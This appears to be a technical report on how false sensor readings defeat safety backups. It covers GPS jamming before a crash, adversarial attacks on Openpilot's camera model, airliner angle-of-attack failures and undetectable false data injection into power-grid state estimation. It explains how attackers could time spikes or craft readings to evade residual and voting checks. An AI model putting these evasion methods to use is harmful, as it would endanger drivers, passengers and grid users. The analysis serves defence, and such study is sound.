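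The crew did notice that they had lost GPS, according to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator. When a controller told the pilots that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude, they replied that they were correcting it, had lost GPS and would need a heading. The controller gave them headings, and they changed their planned approach from one that depends on GPS to one that uses radio beams from the ground. A notice in their flight briefing had warned of the jamming.

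The loss of GPS also affected ADS-B, the system aircraft use to broadcast their positions. The interval between recorded data points rose from two to three seconds to about a minute. A separate GPS tracker on the aircraft reported positions throughout the flight, so the jamming evidently did not disable every receiver on board. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS at around the same time, and one had trouble identifying a ground-based navigation aid.

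The military paused the jamming at the controllers' request, and normal ADS-B data returned. Soon afterwards, the crew reported seeing Ruidoso, their destination, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. A supervisor then told the military that it could resume jamming, and the gaps in the data reappeared. The night was clear but moonless, and the Capitan Mountains, more than 10,000 feet high, lay between the aircraft and the airport. The aircraft descended towards Ruidoso and struck the mountains about five minutes after the jamming apparently resumed.

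The jamming and the loss of GPS are well established, but no one has established that they led to the crash. The navigation backups had worked up to the point where the crew chose to continue by sight, and the preliminary report does not determine why the aircraft flew into the mountain. The U.S. Department of the Interior's safety bulletin, *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), says only that jamming "may have contributed" to the crew's loss of navigation capability. The laboratory in Austin goes further and calls the preliminary report the first in which the NTSB has found GPS jamming to be a factor, but the NTSB has not yet named a cause.

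## Driver assistance with a deceived camera: emergency braking and other backups

In a car with driver assistance, the driver is the last check on a false reading and has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Openpilot, a driver assistance system that works in more than 300 car models, uses its camera model for both adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or a safe gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centring, which steers the car. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, assumed that a printed pattern had already deceived the model and tested which of the remaining protections could prevent an accident.

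### The layers behind the camera

The first layer limits the commands that reach the car. Openpilot's interface device blocks any acceleration above 2 m/s² and any braking harder than 3.5 m/s². *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the steering limit as 0.25 degrees per control step of a hundredth of a second. A new camera image arrives every five steps, so one false image can turn the steering by at most 1.25 degrees, which moves a car at 45 mph sideways by about 0.3 millimetres. But the limit, like the outlier test in a GPS localiser, restricts each step and not the total, so an error that persists can turn the steering by 25 degrees in a second.

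The next layers depend on the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. In the design that Chen and colleagues simulated, a collision warning sounds when

time to collision < driver's reaction time + v / a

where v is the car's speed and a is the deceleration the driver can achieve. If the driver does not respond, automatic emergency braking applies 90% of full braking once the time to collision falls below v/3.8, 95% below v/5.8 and full braking below v/9.8, with v in metres a second. A separate warning sounds when the car drifts out of its lane.

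The simulated driver reacts 2.5 seconds after a trigger. The driver brakes hard in response to a collision warning, unexpected acceleration, speeding, a vehicle cutting in or a gap shorter than about one car length. The driver steers back to the centre of the lane in response to a lane-departure warning or when the car is less than half a metre from the lane line.

### Three attacks and the accidents prevented

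The team connected Openpilot's software to MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The car cruised at 50 mph on a dry motorway and approached a slower vehicle from 60 or 230 metres away. In the six scenarios, the vehicle ahead held 30 mph, sped up, slowed down, braked to a stop, moved aside to reveal another vehicle, or had a third vehicle cut in behind it.

The researchers changed the model's outputs directly, by amounts taken from earlier attack studies, instead of putting patterns into the simulated scene. One attack made the vehicle ahead seem 10 metres farther away once it was within 80 metres, 15 metres farther within 25, and 38 metres farther within 20. Another changed the curvature of the planned path by 3% while the car crossed a supposed patch on the road, and the third combined the two. They ran each attack 120 times.

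Without any protection, every run ended in a collision or a lane departure. Openpilot also had accidents in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the vehicle ahead braked to a stop, so the attacks did not cause every accident. The protections prevented these shares:

| Protections | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
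| Emergency braking alone, deceived data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency braking alone, independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| Driver, limits and braking, deceived data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, limits and braking, independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Learned backup controller | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

With 120 runs per cell, differences of a few percentage points mean little. The result for the driver alone against a false distance is also uncertain, because the reported accidents add up to only 52% of runs, which does not fit a prevention rate of 40%.

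The learned controller in the last row was a small neural network that took over the throttle and steering when its own output differed too much from Openpilot's. Although it received correct sensor data, it mostly replaced one kind of accident with another. Under the false-distance attack, it cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but lane departures rose from 17.5% to 65.8%.

### From the start of an attack to the collision

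Under the false-distance attack, emergency braking prevented every accident when it used its own data, but fewer than one in five when it used the falsified data. The warning formula partly explains the difference.

Suppose the vehicle ahead is travelling at 13.4 metres a second (30 mph) and the attacked car is travelling at 16.4, so the gap shrinks by 3 metres a second. The driver can brake at 6 m/s². The gap has just fallen below 20 metres, the range in which the attack adds 38 metres to the measured distance.

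With correct data, the warning would sound at a time to collision of

2.5 + 16.4 / 6 ≈ 5.2 seconds

which corresponds to a gap of 15.7 metres, about 1.4 seconds after this stage of the attack begins. During the driver's reaction time, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres to 8.2. The car then needs to lose only 3 metres a second to match the other vehicle's speed, which takes

3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75 metres

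so more than 7 metres remain.

With the false distance, the software calculates a gap of 38 metres even when the bumpers touch. The time to collision never falls below 38 / 3 ≈ 12.7 seconds, so the warning never sounds. Emergency braking that uses the same distance doesn't act either. This is a common-cause failure: one false number disables the cruise control and both of its backups.

The driver may still notice that the car is too close. If the driver notices at a gap of 4.5 metres, about one car length, the collision happens 1.5 seconds later, one second before the driver would brake. The driver would have to react within 1.25 seconds to prevent it. An emergency braking system with its own sensor would have started braking at a gap of about 13 metres.

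In the simulation, shortening the driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second raised the prevention rate for the false-distance attack only from 40% to 53%. Within about 2 metres of the vehicle ahead, Openpilot's own camera model stopped detecting it, and the car accelerated into it.

### Leaving the lane before the driver can react

Emergency braking prevented about 40% of the accidents caused by false curvature, although it is not designed to keep a car in its lane. Chen and colleagues explain that the car was accelerating towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left the lane. Independent data made almost no difference because this attack leaves the measured distance correct. On an empty road, the brakes would have had nothing to react to.

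Sato and colleagues studied lane centring on open roads, with no vehicle close ahead. Their attack used a road patch patterned to look like dirt, which made Openpilot's model detect lane lines that bend to one side. They added the patch digitally to 40 recorded drives and calculated how the car would move in each, for an attack to the left and one to the right. In at least 97.5% of these 80 cases, the car reached the lane line within 2.5 seconds. It took about 0.9 seconds on average, so a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react would respond about 1.6 seconds too late to keep the car in its lane.

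The 2.5-second figure comes from California's handbook for commercial drivers, which allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and 0.75 to 1 second to act. It describes braking in ordinary driving, and people who rely on automation may be slower. Sato and colleagues cite a simulator study in which 40% of drivers failed to prevent a crash that came 6.2 seconds after Tesla's Autopilot stopped working. On the other hand, a car can reach the lane line without crashing. On a local road it only has to drift 28.5 centimetres to get there, and if nothing is beside the lane, the driver still has some time to steer back.

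The simulated driver in the later study prevented nearly half of the accidents caused by false curvature, despite taking 2.5 seconds to react. Evidently, either that attack was slower than the road patch or the driver was already braking for the vehicle ahead. Shortening the reaction time to 1 second raised the share prevented to 77.5%, a much larger gain than against the false distance. On a slippery road with a quarter of the normal friction, the driver, command limits and deceived emergency braking together prevented only 18% of these accidents, compared with 47% on a dry road.

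Sato and colleagues also tested the backups on a real car, a 2019 Toyota Camry running Openpilot at 28 mph. They inserted the false lane lines in software and placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane lines. Toyota's collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Toyota's emergency braking never activated, although the attack did not alter its data.

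Independent data were therefore not enough in this test. Emergency braking must also recognise the danger early, which is harder when the car swerves towards an object beside the lane than when it approaches a vehicle straight ahead. The braking system might have worked better against a real vehicle, because cardboard reflects radar much more weakly than a car does.

In this study, the team printed the patch and the road at one-twelfth scale and pointed Openpilot's camera at them, rather than driving a full-size car over a printed patch. Openpilot computed a steering angle of 24.5 degrees, close to the 23.4 degrees the attack was designed to produce. The team also tested five methods of filtering the camera image, but at settings that left normal driving unharmed, the attack still succeeded in 99% to 100% of cases.

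### Protections that interfere with one another

Against the combined attack, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents. Adding command limits and emergency braking lowered that to between 50% and 51.7%. Chen and colleagues blame the emergency braking, which overrode the driver because they had given it the highest priority. Most accidents in these runs were lane departures, which a driver can correct better than brakes can.

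The team's own results suggest that the command limits were at least partly responsible. Without emergency braking, the driver and the limits together prevented just 38.3%, so the drop appeared when the team added the limits, and emergency braking then recovered some of it. The driver braked in 59% of runs with the limits and 64% without them, and steered in 32.5% of runs either way, so the interventions were about as frequent with the limits but less successful. The limits may have weakened the driver's commands, although the limits had the lowest priority and should not have done so. The team did not test the driver and emergency braking without the limits, so it is unclear which protections conflicted.

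Chen and colleagues note that some production vehicles disable emergency braking entirely while driver assistance is active. Turning off stability control can also turn off emergency braking. For cars that work this way, GRVA's *UN R152* (2026), a proposal before the United Nations working party on automated vehicles, would require at least two deliberate actions by the driver, so that pressing a single button cannot disable emergency braking.

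### Do production cars have an independent sensor?

US rules do not settle this. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes emergency braking as using "various sensor technologies" and sets requirements for what the car must do. The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, according to the summary in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

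SAE Media's *Mobileye Ready to Meet FMVSS 127 with Vision-Only System* reports that Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, is confident of meeting the emergency-braking rule with one front-facing camera, while other companies use at least two sensors. If lane centring and cruise control use that camera too, a pattern that deceives them could also deceive the emergency braking. A second sensor helps against an attack that hides an obstacle from the camera only if that sensor can trigger the brakes by itself.

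Most new American cars have some form of emergency braking. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, reports that 20 manufacturers have now fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all light vehicles. The pledge's performance standard is low, and many current systems do much better. A system qualifies if it slows the car by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both.

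The stricter federal rule is due to take effect in September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 the regulator proposed delaying it until September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These preliminary results came from ordinary safety tests without sensor attacks. The perfect score for independent braking in the simulation is therefore a poor guide to how current cars perform.

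### The price of a more sensitive backup

The simulated system also braked very early. At 50 mph (22.4 metres a second), its first braking threshold is 22.4 / 3.8, or 5.9 seconds. A car approaching a vehicle travelling at 30 mph would therefore brake at 90% of full force when the gap was about 53 metres, although hard braking needs only about 7 metres of that gap to match the speeds. Chen and colleagues do not report how often such a system would brake needlessly in normal traffic. Toyota's system, by contrast, brakes only when a collision is extremely likely, according to the Camry's manual. This reduces false alarms but may also explain why the system did nothing in ten collisions.

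False braking endangers the traffic behind. If two cars travel at the same speed v and can brake equally hard, the second driver, with a reaction time t, needs a gap of at least

v·t

to avoid a collision when the first car stops without warning. At 50 mph and 2.5 seconds, that is 56 metres, more than many drivers leave.

The American rule includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two stationary vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. Automatic braking may add no more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of deceleration. Manufacturers objected that two scenarios reveal little about false braking on real roads, and one industry group warned that a car could be programmed to pass any specific test. NHTSA agreed that the tests are "by no means comprehensive" but kept them as a minimum. In its 2026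 proposal, it asks for more data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

Drivers already complain about unwanted braking. According to GRVA's *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025), France told the UN working party that the French market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The carmakers' association replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress the braking. But drivers take time to react. A car that starts braking at 6 m/s² from 50 mph will have slowed to about 16 mph by the time a driver with a 2.5-second reaction time presses the pedal.

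## Angle-of-attack sensors in airliner accidents

Some flight software pushes an airliner's nose down without waiting for the pilot when it calculates that the aircraft is close to a stall. The calculation depends on sensors that measure the angle of attack. Between 2008 and 2019, false readings from these sensors contributed to three fatal crashes and to an upset that injured more than a hundred people. All four events began with technical faults, not attacks, but they are useful here because flight recorders let investigators trace a false reading through the software to the aircraft's movement.

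### What the sensor measures

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the air flowing towards it. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical value, beyond which the airflow becomes turbulent and lift drops rapidly. This is called a stall, and lowering the nose reduces the angle and lets the wing recover. The sensor is a small vane on the side of the fuselage that lines up with the airflow. The Airbus A330's angle of attack is normally 1 to 10 degrees, and 2 to 3 degrees in cruise, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report on one of the four flights.

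Pilots can see the pitch angle, which is how far the nose points above the horizon, but most airliners do not display the angle of attack. In steady air with the wings level, the two are related roughly by

angle of attack = pitch angle − climb angle

An aircraft flying level with its nose 3 degrees up has an angle of attack of about 3 degrees. If the nose stays at 3 degrees but the aircraft sinks along a path 5 degrees below the horizontal, the angle of attack is 8 degrees. A pilot who watches only the nose can therefore miss an approaching stall, which is a good reason to have software watch for one.

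### Boeing 737 MAX: two sensors, but software that used one

The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots can move the same surface with trim switches. In the original design, MCAS used data from only one of the two sensors.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a fault in the angle-of-attack sensor that fed MCAS. The crew struggled to control the aircraft's pitch before it crashed into the sea, killing 181 passengers and eight crew, according to World of Aviation (2019). The recording described by AirInsight (2019) ended less than 12 minutes after take-off. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the aircraft had had similar trouble on its previous flight, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final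 Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019). That crew landed, but their report of the defect was incomplete and nobody fixed it. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. CAPA's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists the interim findings. The left and right angle-of-attack sensors began to give different readings, and the mismatch lasted until near the crash. The left control column started shaking to warn of a stall, and the two pilots' displays gave different guidance. MCAS then moved the trim nose-down four times without a command from the crew.

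Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. According to the NTSB, an object, most likely a bird, tore off the vane, and the Ethiopian investigators left the evidence for this out of their final report. But that report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, also attributes the repeated nose-down commands to a false angle-of-attack reading, so the dispute over the bird does not affect that part of the explanation.

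MCAS was so dangerous partly because it could act again and again. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that it should have become ready to act again only after the angle of attack had fallen below the threshold. Instead, it reset whenever the pilots used their trim switches. Their attempt to correct the false command therefore prepared the next one. If the software adds an amount u of nose-down trim each time and the pilots remove w, then

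nose-down trim after n rounds = n × (u − w)

As with GPS spoofing, limiting the size of each step did not limit the total. Leeham News gives the number of rounds on the Lion Air flight as 24. If each activation added 10 units of nose-down trim and the pilots removed 9, the aircraft would have 24 units after those rounds, more than twice what a single activation could produce.

No automatic check stopped the sequence, which left the crew as the remaining check, and they did not stop it in time. Boeing followed US guidance in assuming that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer. They had to recognise an unfamiliar failure while dealing with conflicting instruments and a stall warning. Boeing had not examined what repeated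 false MCAS activations would do, and an international panel of regulators found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function during certification, as AVweb's *Review Panel* reports.

### Disagreement between two sensors

Comparing the two sensors' readings would have exposed the fault on the Ethiopian flight, because they disagreed for almost all of the time that mattered. A comparison of two sensors cannot show which one is right, but MCAS could have been designed to switch off whenever they disagreed, and the pilots could have flown without it.

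The redesign follows this reasoning. The US regulator's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020) listed the use of a single sensor, the resets that led to repeated commands, and the amount of trim MCAS could apply as separate safety issues. According to Leeham News, the software now disables MCAS and the related Speed Trim function if the two sensors disagree, and neither function is essential for flying the aircraft. AVweb's *737 MAX* describes further limits on nose-down commands and trim authority. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also describes new display software that alerts the pilots when the sensors disagree.

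The comparison protects against a false reading from one sensor. If both sensors are wrong in the same way, it finds no disagreement, and MCAS may still act. The limits on MCAS's authority are then the main protection, because they do not depend on how many sensors are wrong or why. EASA, the European regulator, says in its *B737 MAX Return to Service Report* that it quickly widened its review beyond MCAS to the whole flight control system.

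Switching MCAS off works because the aircraft can fly without it. On Airbus aircraft such as the A320 and A330, computers are in control throughout the flight and need a continuous angle-of-attack reading. These aircraft carry three sensors so that the computers can reject a faulty one and continue. The next two cases show two ways this can fail.

### XL Airways Germany 888T: two frozen sensors against one

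An Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan on 27 November 2008, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems as part of its return from XL Airways Germany to its owner, Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the fuselage without covering the angle-of-attack sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), written by two employees of the BEA, the French accident investigator, describes what followed.

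Water had entered two of the three sensors, and it froze during the cruise. According to BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, this happened at about 32,000 feet, and the two sensors did not move again before the crash. The investigators later showed that a high-pressure jet could force a little water into the casing, enough to block the sensor once the water froze. The crew did not notice the stuck readings, which Albright gives as 4.2 and 3.8 degrees in *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA*.

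The two frozen sensors gave such similar readings that the computers treated the third, which still worked, as the outlier. One badly done rinse had caused both sensors to freeze, and this common-cause failure defeated the vote. Placing the two sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage did not protect them.

At about 4,000 feet, the crew decided to test the software meant to prevent a stall. They reduced thrust and waited for it to act. The software depended on the frozen readings, so it did not respond as the aircraft slowed. The computers also used those readings to calculate the speeds at which the protection would take effect, so the speed display was wrong and gave the crew a false reference for judging when the test had gone too far.

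The stall warning then sounded at close to the correct angle of attack, which David and Sartorius take as evidence that the third sensor was working. The computers' stall protection had discarded that sensor's correct reading, but the warning system still used it, and the warning gave the captain a chance to recover. The captain added thrust and lowered the nose.

By then, the automatic trim had moved the stabiliser fully nose-up to hold the aircraft level as it slowed. The flight computers switched to direct law, a reduced mode without automatic trim. The extra thrust and rising speed pushed the nose up harder than the captain, who neither turned the trim wheel nor kept the thrust down, could counter with the stick. The nose rose above 50 degrees, and the aircraft climbed about 1,000 feet and then fell into the sea.

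The frozen sensors alone did not make the crash inevitable. They had disabled the stall protection without otherwise affecting the flight, and the danger came when the crew deliberately slowed down and relied on that protection to take over. The crew would have had no reason to do this on a normal flight. David and Sartorius also point to the improvised programme, the low altitude and the crew's lack of training for such tests.

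### Frozen readings that trigger the protection

The same kind of blockage can have the opposite effect. The angle of attack at which an Airbus's stall protection activates depends on the aircraft's speed, so a frozen reading that is harmless during the climb can later exceed the limit. This happened to an Airbus A321 near Pamplona on 5 November 2014. According to SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the limit was 0.3 degrees below the recorded angle when the autopilot disconnected, and the computers lowered the nose.

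About a minute into the descent, the computers rejected the third sensor, the only one that was not frozen, because it disagreed with the other two. The pilots could hold the aircraft level only by keeping the stick about two thirds of the way back. The aircraft's fault display also pointed to the third sensor. On advice from technicians on the ground, the crew switched off the unit connected to that sensor, but this changed nothing, so they switched the unit back on. The technicians later worked out that the other two sensors might have frozen.

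The aircraft had lost 4,000 feet. According to BFU (2015), the German investigator's interim report, normal stick movements could not stop the falsely triggered protection. The crew had to deactivate two of the three air data units, which forced the computers into alternate law, a mode with less automatic protection. Here, removing the automatic function was safer than trying to correct the vote.

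All three sensors can also fail together. EASA's *EAD 2012-0264-E* (2012) describes an A330 on which every angle-of-attack sensor became blocked during the climb. The stall protection activated when the aircraft's Mach number increased. EASA suspected that a type of mounting plate on the sensors had contributed. With all three sensors stuck at the same angle, their readings would agree perfectly in a vote, and a fourth sensor with the same plate might only have added another matching false reading.

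### Qantas 72: a false reading at the wrong moment

In the third case, two of the three sensors and their processing units worked correctly throughout. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet over the Indian Ocean when one processing unit began to send false values, called spikes, mixed with correct data. The unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another. Its self-tests did not detect the problem in the angle-of-attack data, so it marked the false readings as valid.

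Two minutes later, the aircraft suddenly pitched down. Its nose reached 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the captain's stick had no effect for about two seconds. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

To catch this kind of false reading, the flight computers compared all three sensors 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected its unit for the rest of the flight. But to control the aircraft, they used the average of sensor 1 on the left and sensor 2 on the right rather than the middle value. This was because sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right side, and when the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct sensor on the left.

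To keep a brief error out of this average, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds when sensor 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the middle value. Then they accepted the next pair of readings without comparing them with the third sensor. Airbus assumed that by then a brief spike would be over, and that a longer error would have led the computers to reject the unit.

Two short spikes could get around both rules. The first started the hold but ended within a second, so the computers did not reject the unit. If another spike was present exactly when the hold ended, they took it as genuine. Airbus reproduced the first pitch-down in a simulation with these values:

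| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the first spike | False | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| Between the spikes | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds after the first spike began | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After the second spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | Gradually falling from 26° |

The 26 degrees is the average of 50.6 and 2.3, whereas the middle value of the three sensors would still have been about 2.3. The danger came from the time between spikes rather than their number. A second spike half a second after the first would have fallen within the hold and had no effect. If it had come two seconds after the first, the computers would have started another hold.

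A filter that limits sudden changes then made the error last longer. The computers did not apply the filter to the first reading after a hold, so the jump to 26 degrees got through. They applied it to later readings, which slowed the return to the correct value. In the simulation, the false reading lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold, while the nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds.

### What limited the harm on Qantas 72

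The computers could push the nose down only by a limited amount. One protection could move the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees at that moment, and another could add as much as 6 degrees, which together produced the recorded 10 degrees. A larger spike might have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees across the two sensors would have switched the computers to alternate law and removed the first protection. With sensor 2 at 2.3 degrees, sensor 1 would have had to read more than 57.7 degrees.

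Once the command ended, the captain could recover. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. Less than three minutes after the first pitch-down, it pitched down again, but only to 3.5 degrees below the horizon, and lost 400 feet. The crew then diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed.

Having three flight computers also gave little protection against a false input that all of them received. Each computer ran its calculation in two parallel channels and compared the results. The channels read the sensors at slightly different times and disagreed during the first pitch-down, so the computer controlling the elevators gave up control. Another took over, but it used the same sensor data and commanded the second pitch-down. The faults recorded in the computers then forced them into alternate law, which made another pitch-down as large as the first unlikely.

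Near the ground, other rules limited the danger. Below 500 feet, the protection that had moved the elevators by 4 degrees acted only if a high reading lasted two seconds, but the computers rejected any unit that was wrong for more than one second. The other protection was off at low speed and whenever the landing gear or flaps were out. In Airbus's simulations of a false command just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB therefore considered it very unlikely that this error could have destroyed the aircraft.

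The crew had no clear message about which unit to switch off, and a stream of false stall and overspeed warnings made the fault harder to diagnose. The warning system used each unit's data separately, which preserved the correct stall warning on the XL Airways flight but caused false alarms here. The same Qantas aircraft had had the same failure in 2006. That time, the crew noticed a faint fault light and switched off the unit's air data, and the warnings stopped. The spikes had not affected the flight path in the roughly 30 minutes before the crew did this.

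### How a repair introduced the error

The hold period came from an attempt to fix a voting problem. The A330 and its sister model, the A340, originally used the same angle-of-attack algorithm as the A320. During an A340 test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected the correct one. Airbus redesigned the algorithm and added the hold. It set the hold at 1.2 seconds, the longest an old reading could safely be used during a rapid manoeuvre, and required a fresh reading afterwards.

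Airbus's safety assessment considered a false angle of attack that would push the nose down. It identified two units failing in the same way as a possible cause, but not one unit producing two spikes. The sensor unit's manufacturer had not identified this failure in its own analysis either. The ATSB thinks engineers could probably have found the problem by systematically trying different inputs in every mode, especially when the system switches from holding a value to accepting a new one.

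After the accident, Airbus removed the hold. The new algorithm compares the three sensors more thoroughly and checks for oscillating readings. If it detects a problem, it rejects the unit for the rest of the flight and suppresses false stall warnings based on that unit's data. The ATSB also mentions simpler checks that could have helped, such as rejecting impossible values. A reading of 50.6 degrees is far outside the normal range for an airliner in cruise.

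### From faults to deliberate false readings

An attacker would make most of the probability estimates in these cases useless. The false pitch-down on Qantas 72 was the only known case in 28 million flight hours, or about

1 / 28,000,000 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

This met the certification standard for an event that can seriously injure a few people but is unlikely to destroy the aircraft. The calculation describes how often the fault occurs by itself, but someone who could control the readings and knew about the hold could deliberately produce two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

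The same problem affects estimates for several sensors. Airbus had calculated from analyses of equipment failures that two units would send matching false data less than once in a billion flight hours. The later A330 with three blocked sensors shows that a shared physical cause can invalidate such a calculation even without an attacker. A deliberate attack could also make the readings agree more closely than ice did.

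An attacker could also choose more believable values. A range check would catch 50.6 degrees in cruise, but a smaller error might pass it and still exceed the threshold for a nose-down command. An attack that conceals the true angle, as with the frozen A320 sensors, would also require the aircraft to approach a stall, because losing the protection has no effect until then. A false high reading is more direct because it causes the software itself to push the nose down.

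The software and aircraft would respond the same way to a given set of readings, whatever caused them. The original MCAS could repeatedly push the nose down if one sensor falsely reported a high angle, whether a bird or a person had caused the error. On the redesigned aircraft, someone who falsified one sensor's readings could probably disable MCAS, but the pilots can fly without it. To trigger MCAS, an attacker would have to make both sensors agree on a high angle, and the system's limited authority would still restrict the effect. The accidents show the possible consequences of an attack but not its likelihood, because they provide no evidence of how an attacker could gain access to the sensors.

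Comparing angle of attack with pitch and climb angle could catch some errors that voting misses. If an aircraft's nose is 12 degrees up in level flight, an angle-of-attack reading stuck at 4 degrees would imply a climb of about 8 degrees, but the altimeter would show no climb. This would work even if all three vanes had frozen at the same angle. But on the A330, each unit supplies both angle of attack and pitch, so the comparison has to use pitch from a different unit. Otherwise, one compromised unit could falsify both values consistently.

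## False meter readings in the power grid

Software can check an aircraft's angle of attack against its pitch and climb angle because physics links the three. Control centres for power grids similarly check hundreds or thousands of meter readings against one another, using the equations that govern how electricity flows. An attacker who knows these equations can choose false readings that satisfy all of them.

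### State estimation

A transmission grid consists of lines and buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. Meters measure the power flowing along lines and the power entering or leaving the grid at each bus. In a process called state estimation, operators use these readings to estimate the grid's state, which is the size and phase angle of the voltage at every bus. The phase angle is how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of the voltage at a reference bus. Software can use the state to calculate the flow on every line and predict what would happen if a line failed.

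A common simplification, the DC model, treats all voltages as equal in size and makes the flow on a line proportional to the difference between the phase angles at its ends. The readings then follow

z = Hx + e

where z lists the m meter readings, x the n unknown angles and e the meters' errors. The matrix H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. Grids have more meters than unknowns. A 300-bus test grid that researchers often use has 1,122 meters, for example. The software chooses the state that fits all the readings best, by weighted least squares:

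x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is what the estimate leaves unexplained:

r = z − Hx̂

If the residual's length ‖r‖ exceeds a threshold τ, at least one reading is probably bad. As in the residual test for a single moving vehicle, the threshold comes from the chi-square distribution, here with m − n degrees of freedom. After an alarm, the software usually removes the reading whose residual is largest for its type of meter, then estimates again. *Pseudo-Feature Padding* (2026) still describes flagging bad data with a residual threshold.

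### Errors that leave no trace

Engineers had assumed that bad readings would produce large residuals. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this need not be so, a result they had first presented at a conference in 2009. If an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, for any list of errors c, the estimate shifts by exactly c and the residual does not change:

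new estimate = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings are what uncompromised meters would give if the true state were x + c. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because the attack leaves the residual unchanged. In the DC model, the theorem also sets no limit on the size of c.

A grid of three buses shows how this works. Identical lines join the buses in a triangle, the third bus is the reference, and the other two have angles x₁ and x₂. A meter on each line measures x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂, in suitable units. The true angles are 3 and 1, and all three meters count equally:

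| Readings | Estimated x₁, x₂ | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (all correct) | 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 2 (first false) | 3.67, 1.33 | 0.33, −0.33, −0.33 |
| 4, 1, 3 (first and third false) | 4, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Raising only the first reading produces a residual, but raising the first and third together is an attack of the form Hc, with c = (1, 0). The software then accepts a wrong state because it fits the readings perfectly.

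A small error can pass the test even if it does not fit the equations. Suppose each meter has a typical error of 0.1 and the test uses the 5% threshold, 3.841. If the other meters are exactly right, a false first reading can be up to 0.34 too high without raising an alarm, which shifts the estimate of x₁ by up to 0.23. Liu and colleagues show that the size of such errors is limited when the attacker does not control enough meters for an attack of the form Hc.

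### Detecting a false reading and identifying it

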